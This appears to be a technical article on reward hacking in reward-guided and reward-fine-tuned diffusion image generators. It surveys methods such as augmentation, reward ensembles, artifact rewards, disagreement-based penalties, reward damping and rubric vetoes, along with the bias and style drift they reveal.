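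The robust network is only partly independent of the guiding one because both have the same architecture. The table also includes no measure of realism. But the result agrees with the CLIPDraw experiment, where using altered copies of the image also improved results on held-out evaluators.

Guiding with the robust network worked slightly better still, and the ordinary network recognized the resulting images almost as strongly as real photographs. Shen and colleagues conclude that only additional training can fully remove misleading gradients. They also list smoothed-gradient attacks among the common ways to make adversarial examples, so following an averaged gradient does not guarantee a meaningful change. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* smooths the reward differently, using one tiny worst-case change instead of several visible ones.

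### Results with a new step size

The main experiments combine augmentation with the Polyak step size, which sets the length of each guidance step from the gradient:

$$x_{t-1} \;\leftarrow\; x_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert}{\lVert g_t\rVert^2}\,g_t .$$

Dividing by the gradient's squared length makes a step shorter when the gradient is steep and longer when it is flat. Shen and colleagues built their method on FreeDoM. When the unguided model produced right-facing faces, FreeDoM failed to turn some of them to the left within 50 sampling steps, but the new step size succeeded.

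They compared the full method with four others on a face model trained on CelebA-HQ. One of the four, Universal Guidance, can take several gradient steps at each noise level. Each task used 1,000 sketches, text descriptions or maps of facial regions as conditions.

| Method | Region distance | FID | Sketch distance | FID | Text distance | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Guidance | 2247.2 | 39.9 | 52.2 | 47.2 | 12.08 | 44.3 |
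| LGD-MC | 2088.5 | 39.0 | 49.5 | 54.5 | 11.84 | 41.7 |
| FreeDoM | 1657.0 | 38.7 | 34.2 | 52.2 | 11.17 | 46.1 |
| MPGD-Z | 1976.0 | 39.8 | 37.2 | 54.2 | 10.78 | 42.5 |
| Augmentation and Polyak steps | 1575.7 | 33.3 | 30.4 | 41.3 | 10.72 | 41.3 |

The full method scored best in every column. The distances appear to be computed with the same networks that provided the guidance, so FID is more independent evidence. The full method improved FID over FreeDoM by 4.9 to 10.9 points, though 1,000 images is a small sample for FID.

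A separate test on the facial regions suggests that augmentation did not cause the closer match. Polyak steps alone lowered FreeDoM's distance from 1657 to 1504, lower than the full method's 1576. Augmentation may have made the faces more realistic but the match less close, though Shen and colleagues do not report FID for Polyak steps alone.

The step size also helped without augmentation. In a test on human motion, a formula measured how far a walking figure ended from its target and how badly it collided with obstacles. The test used no augmentation because there was no guiding network to exploit. For one prompt, the target error fell from 1.64 with FreeDoM to 0.43, and the collision penalty fell from 7.55 to 0.31.

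In a text-guidance test on ImageNet, the smaller CLIP-B/16 guided the diffusion model and the larger CLIP-L/14 scored the results. The full method reached 27.7, compared with 25.9 for FreeDoM, 25.7 for Universal Guidance, 25.1 for MPGD-Z and 24.3 for LGD-MC. LGD-MC averages over ten copies with Gaussian noise, so its low score fits the argument that ten copies are too few, although the methods also differ in other ways.

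The images were scored by a different network from the one used for guidance, but both were CLIP models, which can share errors. FreeDoM and Universal Guidance sometimes produced badly shaped objects, which Shen and colleagues attribute to misleading gradients. No method reliably followed prompts about position, such as "a truck below a horse", and Shen and colleagues attribute this to CLIP. Using altered copies of the image cannot add knowledge that the reward network lacks.

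All the methods except LGD-MC also used time travel, which adds noise back to a sample and repeats the step. An earlier version of Shen and colleagues' paper includes a proof that this repetition brings samples closer to the distribution of real images. But for a 256×256 image and 100 sampling steps, the guaranteed improvement is effectively zero. In the MPGD lipstick experiment, more repetitions produced artifacts because each one applied the reward's gradient again.

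### Which errors an ensemble cancels

Altered copies cannot correct a mistake that the reward network makes about every version of an image, but a set of different reward networks, called an ensemble, might. The simplest ensemble takes a weighted sum of the rewards, which also averages their gradients.

Suppose four rewards each have a useful slope of 1 along the manifold and a slope of 5 off it. Each off-manifold slope combines a slope of 3 in a direction all four rewards share with a slope of 4 in a direction unique to that reward. All these directions are perpendicular to each other, so $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$. Averaging the rewards keeps the useful and shared slopes but cuts each unique slope to 1. The four unique slopes then combine to a slope of 2, and the total off-manifold slope is $\sqrt{3^2+2^2} \approx 3.6$.

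| Rewards averaged | Off-manifold slope, with a common error | Share of the gain from leaving the manifold | Off-manifold slope, no common error | Share of the gain from leaving the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 96% | 5.0 | 96% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 93% | 2.5 | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 90% | 0.5 | 20% |

Adding more rewards therefore helps much less if they share errors. Many popular ones probably do, since PickScore and HPSv2 both start from CLIP models of the same size. ImageReward builds on BLIP, another image-text model, so it should add more independent information.

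### Four rewards in noise optimisation

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, tested an ensemble without changing the generator's weights. They optimised the starting noise of generators that produce an image in one step, so the gradient passes through the generator only once. With $G$ for the generator, $z$ for the noise and $n$ for the number of values in it, the method climbs

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,r_i\big(G(z)\big) + (n-1)\log\lVert z\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2 .$$

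The four rewards $r_i$ are the CLIP score, HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore, each with a weight $\lambda_i$. The last two terms keep the noise at its usual length but place no limit on its pattern. The method takes 50 steps, limits the size of each gradient, and keeps the image with the highest combined reward.

The table shows results for SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion 2.1. The first three scores come from a network that answers questions about whether objects have the requested colour, shape and texture.

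| Reward optimised | Colour | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 0.445 | 0.569 | 5.65 |
| CLIP score | 0.663 | 0.550 | 0.662 | 5.48 |
| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 5.75 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.507 | 0.624 | 5.71 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.610 | 0.733 | 5.61 |
| All four | 0.783 | 0.624 | 0.747 | 5.70 |

The ensemble had the best scores for colour, shape and texture, and raised the aesthetic score slightly. But ImageReward alone achieved 92% to 95% of the ensemble's gain on the first three scores. ImageReward's advantage may partly reflect errors it shares with the network answering the questions, because both build on BLIP.

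A smaller test, with 50 prompts per category, gives more direct evidence about reward hacking. Optimising only the CLIP score raised it from 0.362 to 0.483 and improved the colour score by 9.7 points. Optimising all four rewards raised the CLIP score only to 0.437 but improved the colour score by 21.7 points, so the extra CLIP score from optimising CLIP alone did not make the colours more accurate. The four-reward ensemble took 20 seconds per image instead of 10 and used 15 GB of memory instead of 10 GB.

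People preferred SD-Turbo's images with ReNO to those without it in 77% of comparisons. That study used all four rewards, so it does not show whether an ensemble produces better-looking images than ImageReward alone. The small number of steps and the limit on the length of the noise vector may also have prevented some reward hacking.

The results also show a weakness that the rewards share. On GenEval, which checks images with an object detector, the share of SD-Turbo images with both requested objects rose from 51% to 82%, but the share with objects in the right positions rose only from 7% to 12%. Three generators that started with colour scores between 0.55 and 0.65 all finished at 0.78 or 0.79. Eyring and colleagues suggest that the reward models' limited ability to assess how objects fit together limits the results.

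### Finding the blind spot in fine-tuning

An ensemble is also only a partial remedy in reward fine-tuning. Hong and colleagues trained their image generator on HPS, on Grounding DINO (an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present), and on both. HPS alone led to oversaturated colours, while the detector alone led to simple scenes centred on a few objects. Using both gave steadier improvements across the evaluators, but colours were still oversaturated and bodies and objects still malformed.

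Their test on 202 pairs of clean and flawed images suggests a reason. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. A combined reward would rank those pairs by HPS alone, which was barely better than chance on the full set.

They then added ArtifactReward, which targets these flaws directly. To compute it, they ask an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". An automatic procedure rewrites the question, leaving the model's weights fixed, until the answers best match human labels on about 200 images. The final wording mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic effects.

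ArtifactReward was right on 80% of the pairs, compared with 68% for the best existing reward. The 80% may be too high if the procedure tuned the question on some of the same images. Hong and colleagues also used the new reward in training, with GPT-4o as a separate judge. The table shows results for the larger of their two generators.

| Rewards used in training | Match to the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
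|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| All three | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Training on HPS alone made the images less realistic. Adding the object detector reversed that loss, but adding ArtifactReward raised realism by almost twice as much. A reward that targeted a known weakness of the others was therefore more useful here than another general reward. However, ArtifactReward lowered the aesthetic score, probably in part because the colours became less saturated.

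This training used only the reward's value. Using ArtifactReward for guidance would require backpropagating through a model with seven billion parameters, and that model's gradient might be as exploitable as any other reward gradient. It would be easier to use ArtifactReward to select the best of several finished images.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* also proposes training on several rewards to reduce hacking. The method computes the diffusion model's features once and shares them between the rewards, which limits the added computation.

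### Using disagreement as a warning

Adding rewards together can slow progress on the one that matters most. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on a weighted sum of 80% text accuracy, 10% aesthetic score and 10% ImageReward. Text accuracy improved much more slowly than when they optimised it alone. They therefore optimise a single reward and use the others only to detect images whose score on that reward may be too high.

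For each image $x$, GARDO computes the share of the batch that it beats on the optimised reward, $w(r(x))$, and on each of $K$ auxiliary rewards, $w(r_k(x))$. The warning score is

$$U(x) = w\big(r(x)\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w\big(r_k(x)\big).$$

An image that beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 10% on the aesthetic score and 20% on ImageReward gets a warning score of 0.80. The formula compares ranks, so the rewards can have different scales. GARDO penalizes departures from a reference model only for roughly the 10% of images with the highest warning scores. It also updates the reference model regularly and gives extra credit to good images that differ from others for the same prompt.

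The table gives results after 2,000 training steps on GenEval. Diversity is the average difference between images for one prompt, measured with DINO features.

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity credit | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
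| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO matched the GenEval score of training without a penalty and avoided 86% of the fall in HPSv3, a newer preference model. The GARDO paper also reports the aesthetic score and ImageReward as unseen tests, but GARDO uses both to calculate its warnings, so PickScore and HPSv3 are fairer tests. PickScore and HPSv3 remained slightly below their starting values.

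Penalising every image gave better held-out scores but a much smaller gain on GenEval. An experiment with another training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, compares the methods at more similar rewards. With a penalty on every image, GenEval rose from 0.72 after 400 steps to 0.90 after 1,200, while PickScore fell from 22.54 to 21.96. GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval after 400 steps, with a PickScore of 22.59. Its better PickScore therefore did not come from stopping at a lower reward.

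These comparisons do not isolate the benefit of using disagreement, because GARDO also changes the reference model and the training signal. Penalising a random 10% of images, with all other settings unchanged, would show how much the warning score contributes.

Without any training, guidance could weaken the gradient when the guiding reward ranks an image much higher than the other rewards do. Ranking would require several images for the same prompt, and in the early steps all the rewards would be computed on blurred estimates. This method would also miss errors that all the rewards score highly, such as a warped tennis racket.

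## Reward hacking that realism constraints cannot prevent

A perfect realism constraint would exclude a warped tennis racket, but it would not exclude failures that look realistic. Some of these failures come from the guidance calculation and occur even when the reward is exactly right. Others occur because the reward gives high scores to realistic images nobody asked for.

Dandapanthula and Boffi's Gaussian analysis describes the first kind, and their formulas also cover an example small enough to work by hand.

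### Pushing too hard on a line

Suppose each image is a single number, real images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward is $r(x) = -(x-3)^2/0.2$. The reward peaks at 3, which is a rare but possible value for a real image. With $\beta = 1$, the correct target is proportional to the product of two bell curves, one centered at 0 with variance 1 and the other centered at 3 with variance 0.1. Inverse variances add, so the target has variance $1/(1+10) \approx 0.09$ and mean $30/11 \approx 2.73$.

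Every direction in this space runs along the line, so projecting the gradient onto the tangent directions doesn't change it. Any error in the result must come from something other than a gradient component pointing off the line.

Suppose that, halfway through sampling, the clean images compatible with the noisy one have mean $m$ and variance 0.5. The exact correction averages $e^{r}$ over all of them. Since $e^{r}$ is a bell curve with variance 0.1, the averaging widens it to a bell curve with variance $0.1 + 0.5$. Ordinary guidance scores only the mean and leaves the curve narrow:

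$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x_0)} \mid x_t\big] = -\frac{(m-3)^2}{2\,(0.1+0.5)} + \text{constant}, \qquad r(m) = -\frac{(m-3)^2}{2\,(0.1)}.$$

The correct slope with respect to $m$ is $(3-m)/0.6$, but ordinary guidance uses $(3-m)/0.1$, which is six times too large. At $m = 0$, it uses 30 instead of 5. Backpropagating through the denoiser multiplies both slopes by the same number, so ordinary guidance is still six times too strong.

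The error arises because some of the possible clean images already lie close to 3, and the exact calculation gives those more weight. Scoring the mean treats the image as already fixed at $m$. The factor is 11 at pure noise, when the image is almost entirely undetermined, and falls to 1 at the end of sampling.

Dandapanthula and Boffi's remedy, reward damping, divides the guidance strength by this factor at every step. For a reward of the form $-(x-a)^2$, which makes $\beta$ equal to 5 in the example, the schedule is

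$$\beta_t = \frac{\beta}{1+2\beta s_t^2}, \qquad s_t^2 = \frac{v\,(1-t)^2}{(1-t)^2+t^2 v},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the data and $t$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image. The table applies their formulas to the line.

| Guidance | Mean | Variance | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | −50 |
| Ordinary, full strength | 3.47 | 0.00005 | −1.11 |
| Ordinary, 24% of full strength | 3.46 | 0.09 | −1.53 |
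| Ordinary, 14% of full strength | 2.73 | 0.24 | −1.57 |
| Damped (equals the correct target) | 2.73 | 0.09 | −0.83 |

Ordinary guidance overshoots the peak of the reward and produces almost the same image every time. No constant guidance strength gets both the mean and the variance right. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking, even though the guided samples earn lower rewards than samples from the correct target.

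These results assume a sampler that adds enough fresh noise to make the final image independent of the starting noise. Samplers that add less noise err in the opposite direction, with too small a shift and too much variance. The two errors partly cancel, but no practical noise schedule makes them cancel exactly.

The blur of the clean-image estimate is also only a partial explanation. Flow map reward guidance, a related method, scores the finished image that the sampler would reach from the current point. On the line, it would end at almost exactly 3 with practically no variance, which avoids the overshoot but loses even more variety. No damping schedule corrects that loss.

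### Missing the better kind of image

The second failure can occur when images fall into separate groups, or modes. Suppose half of the data cluster around −5 and half around 5, and the reward is $-R$ for negative numbers and 0 for positive ones. The correct target distribution puts $1/(1+e^{-\beta R})$ of the samples in the positive group, which is 99.3% when $\beta R = 5$. But the reward is flat within each group, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and guidance has no effect. Half of the samples still end up in the negative group, however large $R$ is.

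This reward is an extreme case. When Dandapanthula and Boffi replaced it with a smooth bump centred at 3, guidance did send more samples to the positive group. In general, though, the images a half-denoised sample could become mostly belong to its own group, so a distant group has little influence on the gradient even if its reward is far higher.

Another experiment guided samples on a two-dimensional checkerboard with 18 filled squares and a reward that peaked near the centre. The guided samples had a total variance of 1.93, compared with 0.46 for the correct target, because many remained in distant squares. Together, the two failures mean that guidance leaves too little variety within a group and too much between groups.

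Best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ images and keeps the one with the highest reward, corrects the second failure. In the two-group example, at least one of $n$ images is in the positive group with probability $1-2^{-n}$. For four images, this probability is 94%, and the experiment gave 93%. But best-of-$n$ has no built-in trade-off between reward and closeness to the original model. If $\beta R$ were 1, the target share of images in the positive group would be 73%. Sampling two images would give 75%, but sampling eight would give 99.6%, well above the target.

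### Damping and selection on FLUX

Dandapanthula and Boffi then guided FLUX.1 with ImageReward. For a prompt about an archaeologist brushing paper talismans, ordinary guidance produced an unnatural scene without a brush, while damped guidance showed the brush. Another prompt asked for a split view of a miner above and below ground. Ordinary guidance gave a single dramatic scene instead of the split view, which damping preserved. In a third test, the prompt described a dull market, but the reward scored the picture against a description of a vibrant one. Ordinary guidance brightened only the lamps, while damping improved colour and brightness more evenly.

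The evidence consists of four images per setting, without scores, and the settings make it hard to attribute the improvements to the schedule. The variance of real images is unknown, so the researchers tune $v$. With their values, the damped strength for the miner started at about 33, compared with 100 for ordinary guidance and 50 for a weaker baseline, and stayed below 50 for the first nine tenths of the process. For the archaeologist, it started at about 18. A constant strength of 33 or 18 might have worked as well. For the market, damped guidance was stronger than ordinary guidance at every step, at 67 or more compared with 50, so weaker guidance cannot explain that improvement.

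They measured best-of-$n$ more thoroughly. The prompt asked for a desert diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER", and the reward was a vision-language model's confidence that the image clearly showed the word "ECLIPSE". The table gives that confidence, based on 20 images per method.

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 7–15 |
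| Ordinary guidance | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 11–23 |
| Guidance averaged over eight completions | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 37–76 |
| Damped guidance | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 | about 11–23 |

Ordinary guidance lowered the score it was meant to raise. Damping corrected that, but choosing the best of four unguided images still did better than any single guided image. It also took less time than guiding one image with eight completions. With 16 images to choose from, the methods' results were too close to separate. The same model was used to guide, select and score the images, so the experiment measures how well each method raises the reward, not whether a person would find the sign more legible.

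### When the realistic image is the wrong one

Damping and best-of-$n$ help only if the reward is worth raising. Suppose 5% of FLUX's pictures for the earlier welder prompt are realistic but leave out the welder, and these score 4 points higher because the bright circle is empty. With $\beta = 1$, the correct target multiplies their odds by $e^4 \approx 55$, so a perfect sampler would omit the welder 74% of the time. The best of 20 unguided images would omit the welder 64% of the time.

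Research on adversarial examples distinguishes this problem from the speckle patterns that robust training removes. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, define an on-manifold adversarial example as an image that the classifier gets wrong even though its original label is still the most probable under the true data distribution. To find these, they encoded an image with a generative model of its class, searched nearby codes for one that raised the classifier's loss, and decoded the result. The attacks made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8, rather than adding noise patterns as ordinary attacks did.

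They also built a set of letters in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, scaled and rotated, so that they knew the manifold exactly. The point on the manifold nearest to an ordinary adversarial example was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold almost at right angles. As the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell along with the classifier's test error, while that of ordinary attacks barely changed.

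Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the ordinary mistakes that a network makes on new data. By the same reasoning, a reward model that overrates a realistic image needs better training data or more capacity. Adversarial training teaches it to ignore small perturbations, but swapping one plausible composition for another is a large change. Robust training could make such mistakes more common if it lowers accuracy. In these experiments, robust classifiers needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of ordinary ones. The experiments used classifiers on small images, so the results explain the problem for reward models but don't measure how large it is.

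The missing welder is a different case because the brightness score is correct. The reward omits part of what the user wants, so making it more accurate would not help. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards as lossy compression: many different outputs receive the same score, and strong optimisation moves towards those that are easiest to produce.

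### Drift in style, composition and people

Reward models for human preference leave out a good deal in this way. Hong and colleagues saw saturated colours when HPS was the reward and simple, centred scenes when an object detector was. Both occur in real photographs, as do the repeated poses and dark backgrounds in DiT's bird images under strong guidance.

Some preference models penalize a style even when the prompt asks for it. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) rewrote ordinary captions to request qualities that people usually avoid, such as poor lighting or distorted shapes. They scored two images against the rewritten prompt, one that followed it and one made from the original caption. In one example, the preference model HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the image that followed the prompt and 11.56 to the conventional one. The conventional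 image also scored higher in the two other examples they show, but by a smaller margin. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, whereas attractive AI-generated images typically score between 10 and 15.

Guo, Qian and colleagues trace part of this to how HPSv3's developers collected its data. Annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to take part, and the developers trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This filtering removes careless votes, but also most of the disagreement that would show how much tastes differ.

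The drift can also change who appears in a picture. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used ReNO to optimise the starting noise of three frozen generators. The prompts were ordinary, such as a photo of a person holding a phone. With PickScore as the reward, the share of images that a separate classifier flagged as sexual rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

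In a second test, they started from images of people from particular groups and used prompts that did not mention race or gender. After they optimised with ImageReward or HPS, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the images of Black people as White. ImageReward also changed the apparent gender of more than 39% of the women. Some of these changes could have occurred because the prompt no longer specified the group, so the generator returned to its default. But when Abdel Magid and colleagues scored matched images that differed mainly in race or gender, HPS and ImageReward generally gave the highest scores to those of White people, so the rewards probably contributed.

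This is the most direct evidence about guidance, because the reward's gradient steered generation while the generators' weights stayed fixed. It also shows a loss of diversity that no check on individual images could detect. A photograph of a White doctor is realistic and matches the prompt "a doctor", so the problem is visible only across many images, when almost every doctor is White.

### Rubrics and vetoes

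In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues reported a detailed attempt to find and block such exploits. They used reinforcement learning to fine-tune FLUX.2, a 32-billion-parameter image generator. They trained the preference reward on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare images from anonymous models. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the fine-tuned model's images with the original model's on 1,000 prompts, so a win rate of 50% means no overall change.

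Optimising the preference reward alone gave a win rate of only 51% at its best checkpoint. The reward kept rising while images increasingly omitted what the prompt requested. Ban and colleagues therefore added two rubrics, lists of yes-or-no questions that a vision-language model answers about each image. The first covers whether everything requested is present and averages 18 questions per prompt. The second covers whether the image is free of unwanted additions and applies only when the prompt calls for strict adherence. With both rubrics, the win rate rose to 64%.

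They then examined 205 of this model's failures and found two recurring exploits. The model added unrequested garbled text, such as meaningless letters on a napkin. It also drifted towards photographs when the prompt asked for another style. When asked for a storybook illustration in the manner of Elsa Beskow, it produced an image that looked photorealistic, although the original model had followed the style.

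A separate detector covers each exploit. The text detector examines a single image. The style detector compares the new image with the original model's image for the same prompt, because it is hard to judge from one picture whether a style has drifted. If $z$ is the preference score relative to the average of the batch, and $d$ is 1 when a relevant detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise, training uses

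$$\bar z = z - d\,\max(z, 0).$$

If an image has garbled text, a score of 1.5 becomes 0, but a score of −0.5 stays the same. An image without an exploit gets no bonus, so the model can't increase its reward just by satisfying the detector. Adding the detector's result to the reward as another term would give such a bonus. The table shows win rates with each of two preference rewards.

| Training | Arena reward | PickScore |
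|---|---|---|
| Preference reward only | 51% | 46% |
| With rubrics | 64% | 58% |
| With rubrics and detectors as added rewards | 53% | 42% |
| With rubrics and detectors as vetoes | 63% | 57% |
| Average of the rubric model and the veto model | 66% | 63% |

The veto was clearly better than the added reward but did not improve on the rubrics alone, although it changed which images were good. Cleaner text accounted for 9% of the veto model's wins, compared with 3% for the model without detectors. But the veto model also lost outright to the original model on 234 prompts, compared with 204 for the model without detectors. Only 92 prompts were losses for both, which may explain why averaging the two models' weights worked best. Ban and colleagues do not report how often garbled text or style drift remained, so the size of the reduction in hacking is unknown.

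Each setting was run once. A second judge, GPT-5.4, also rated the averaged model highest with both rewards, though with the Arena reward its lead was within the margin of error. In human votes on Arena, the averaged FLUX.2 scored 1202 and the original 1133. By the usual Elo formula, the averaged model would win about 60% of direct comparisons between the two.

### What helps, and what it costs

Better rewards address the cause, but each improvement takes a lot of data or compute and fixes only part of the problem. In Ban and colleagues' experiments, increasing the number of votes used to train the preference reward from 10,000 to 5.6 million raised the final win rate from 54% to 64%. Fine-tuning FLUX.2 took 32 GPUs and about 170,000 generated images, each checked by a 27-billion-parameter model. Like ArtifactReward, the rubrics and vetoes would be more practical for selecting among finished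 images than for guidance, but a detector catches only exploits that somebody has already noticed.

The order in which developers add rewards may also matter. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes starting with a reward for matching the prompt, because a beautiful picture with the wrong content has failed. It then adds an aesthetic reward, followed by a portrait reward that deliberately optimises facial attractiveness. Drift towards more attractive faces can therefore be a goal for some developers, even if others consider it a defect.

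Staying close to the original model limits every kind of drift but also reduces the reward. In the welder example, strengthening the penalty by reducing $\beta$ from 1 to 0.25 would cut the share of pictures without a welder from 74% to 13%, but the average gain from the bright circle would fall from about 2.8 points to 0.3. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) similarly criticises early stopping, which ends optimisation before the images collapse but leaves the cause in place. Staying close to the original model also preserves its biases.

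Human judgement is the usual final check, but it is slow, and people share some of the reward models' preferences. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that raters favour images with attractive faces, whatever the caption, and that models trained on their votes inherit this bias. ImageReward was less affected, possibly because its annotators' instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste. A generator could rise on a leaderboard by making everyone prettier. The risk is greater when votes from the same website are used both to train the reward model and to evaluate the generator, as they were for FLUX.2. Asking people specific questions, such as whether the welder in the caption is present, would avoid some of this bias but takes more work than asking which picture they like.

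### The case for realism constraints

Realism constraints are still useful. Hong and colleagues found structural artifacts under every reward they tried, and penalising these artifacts did not simply replace one kind of hacking with another. They added ArtifactReward to five different combinations of rewards on the smaller of their two generators. Realism rose in all five, by between 0.06 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the match to the prompt improved slightly each time. However, the aesthetic score fell in three of the five, most sharply from 0.60 to 0.52 when the other rewards were HPS and Grounding DINO.

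Realistic failures in a single image are also easier for a user to deal with than adversarial ones. A user who asked for a welder can see that the welder is missing and try again, whereas an adversarial pattern may be invisible and give no clue to what went wrong. Drift across thousands of images is harder to notice, and realism can hide it because each image looks like an acceptable answer to its prompt. Developers can find it only by comparing large sets of guided and unguided images for the same prompts.
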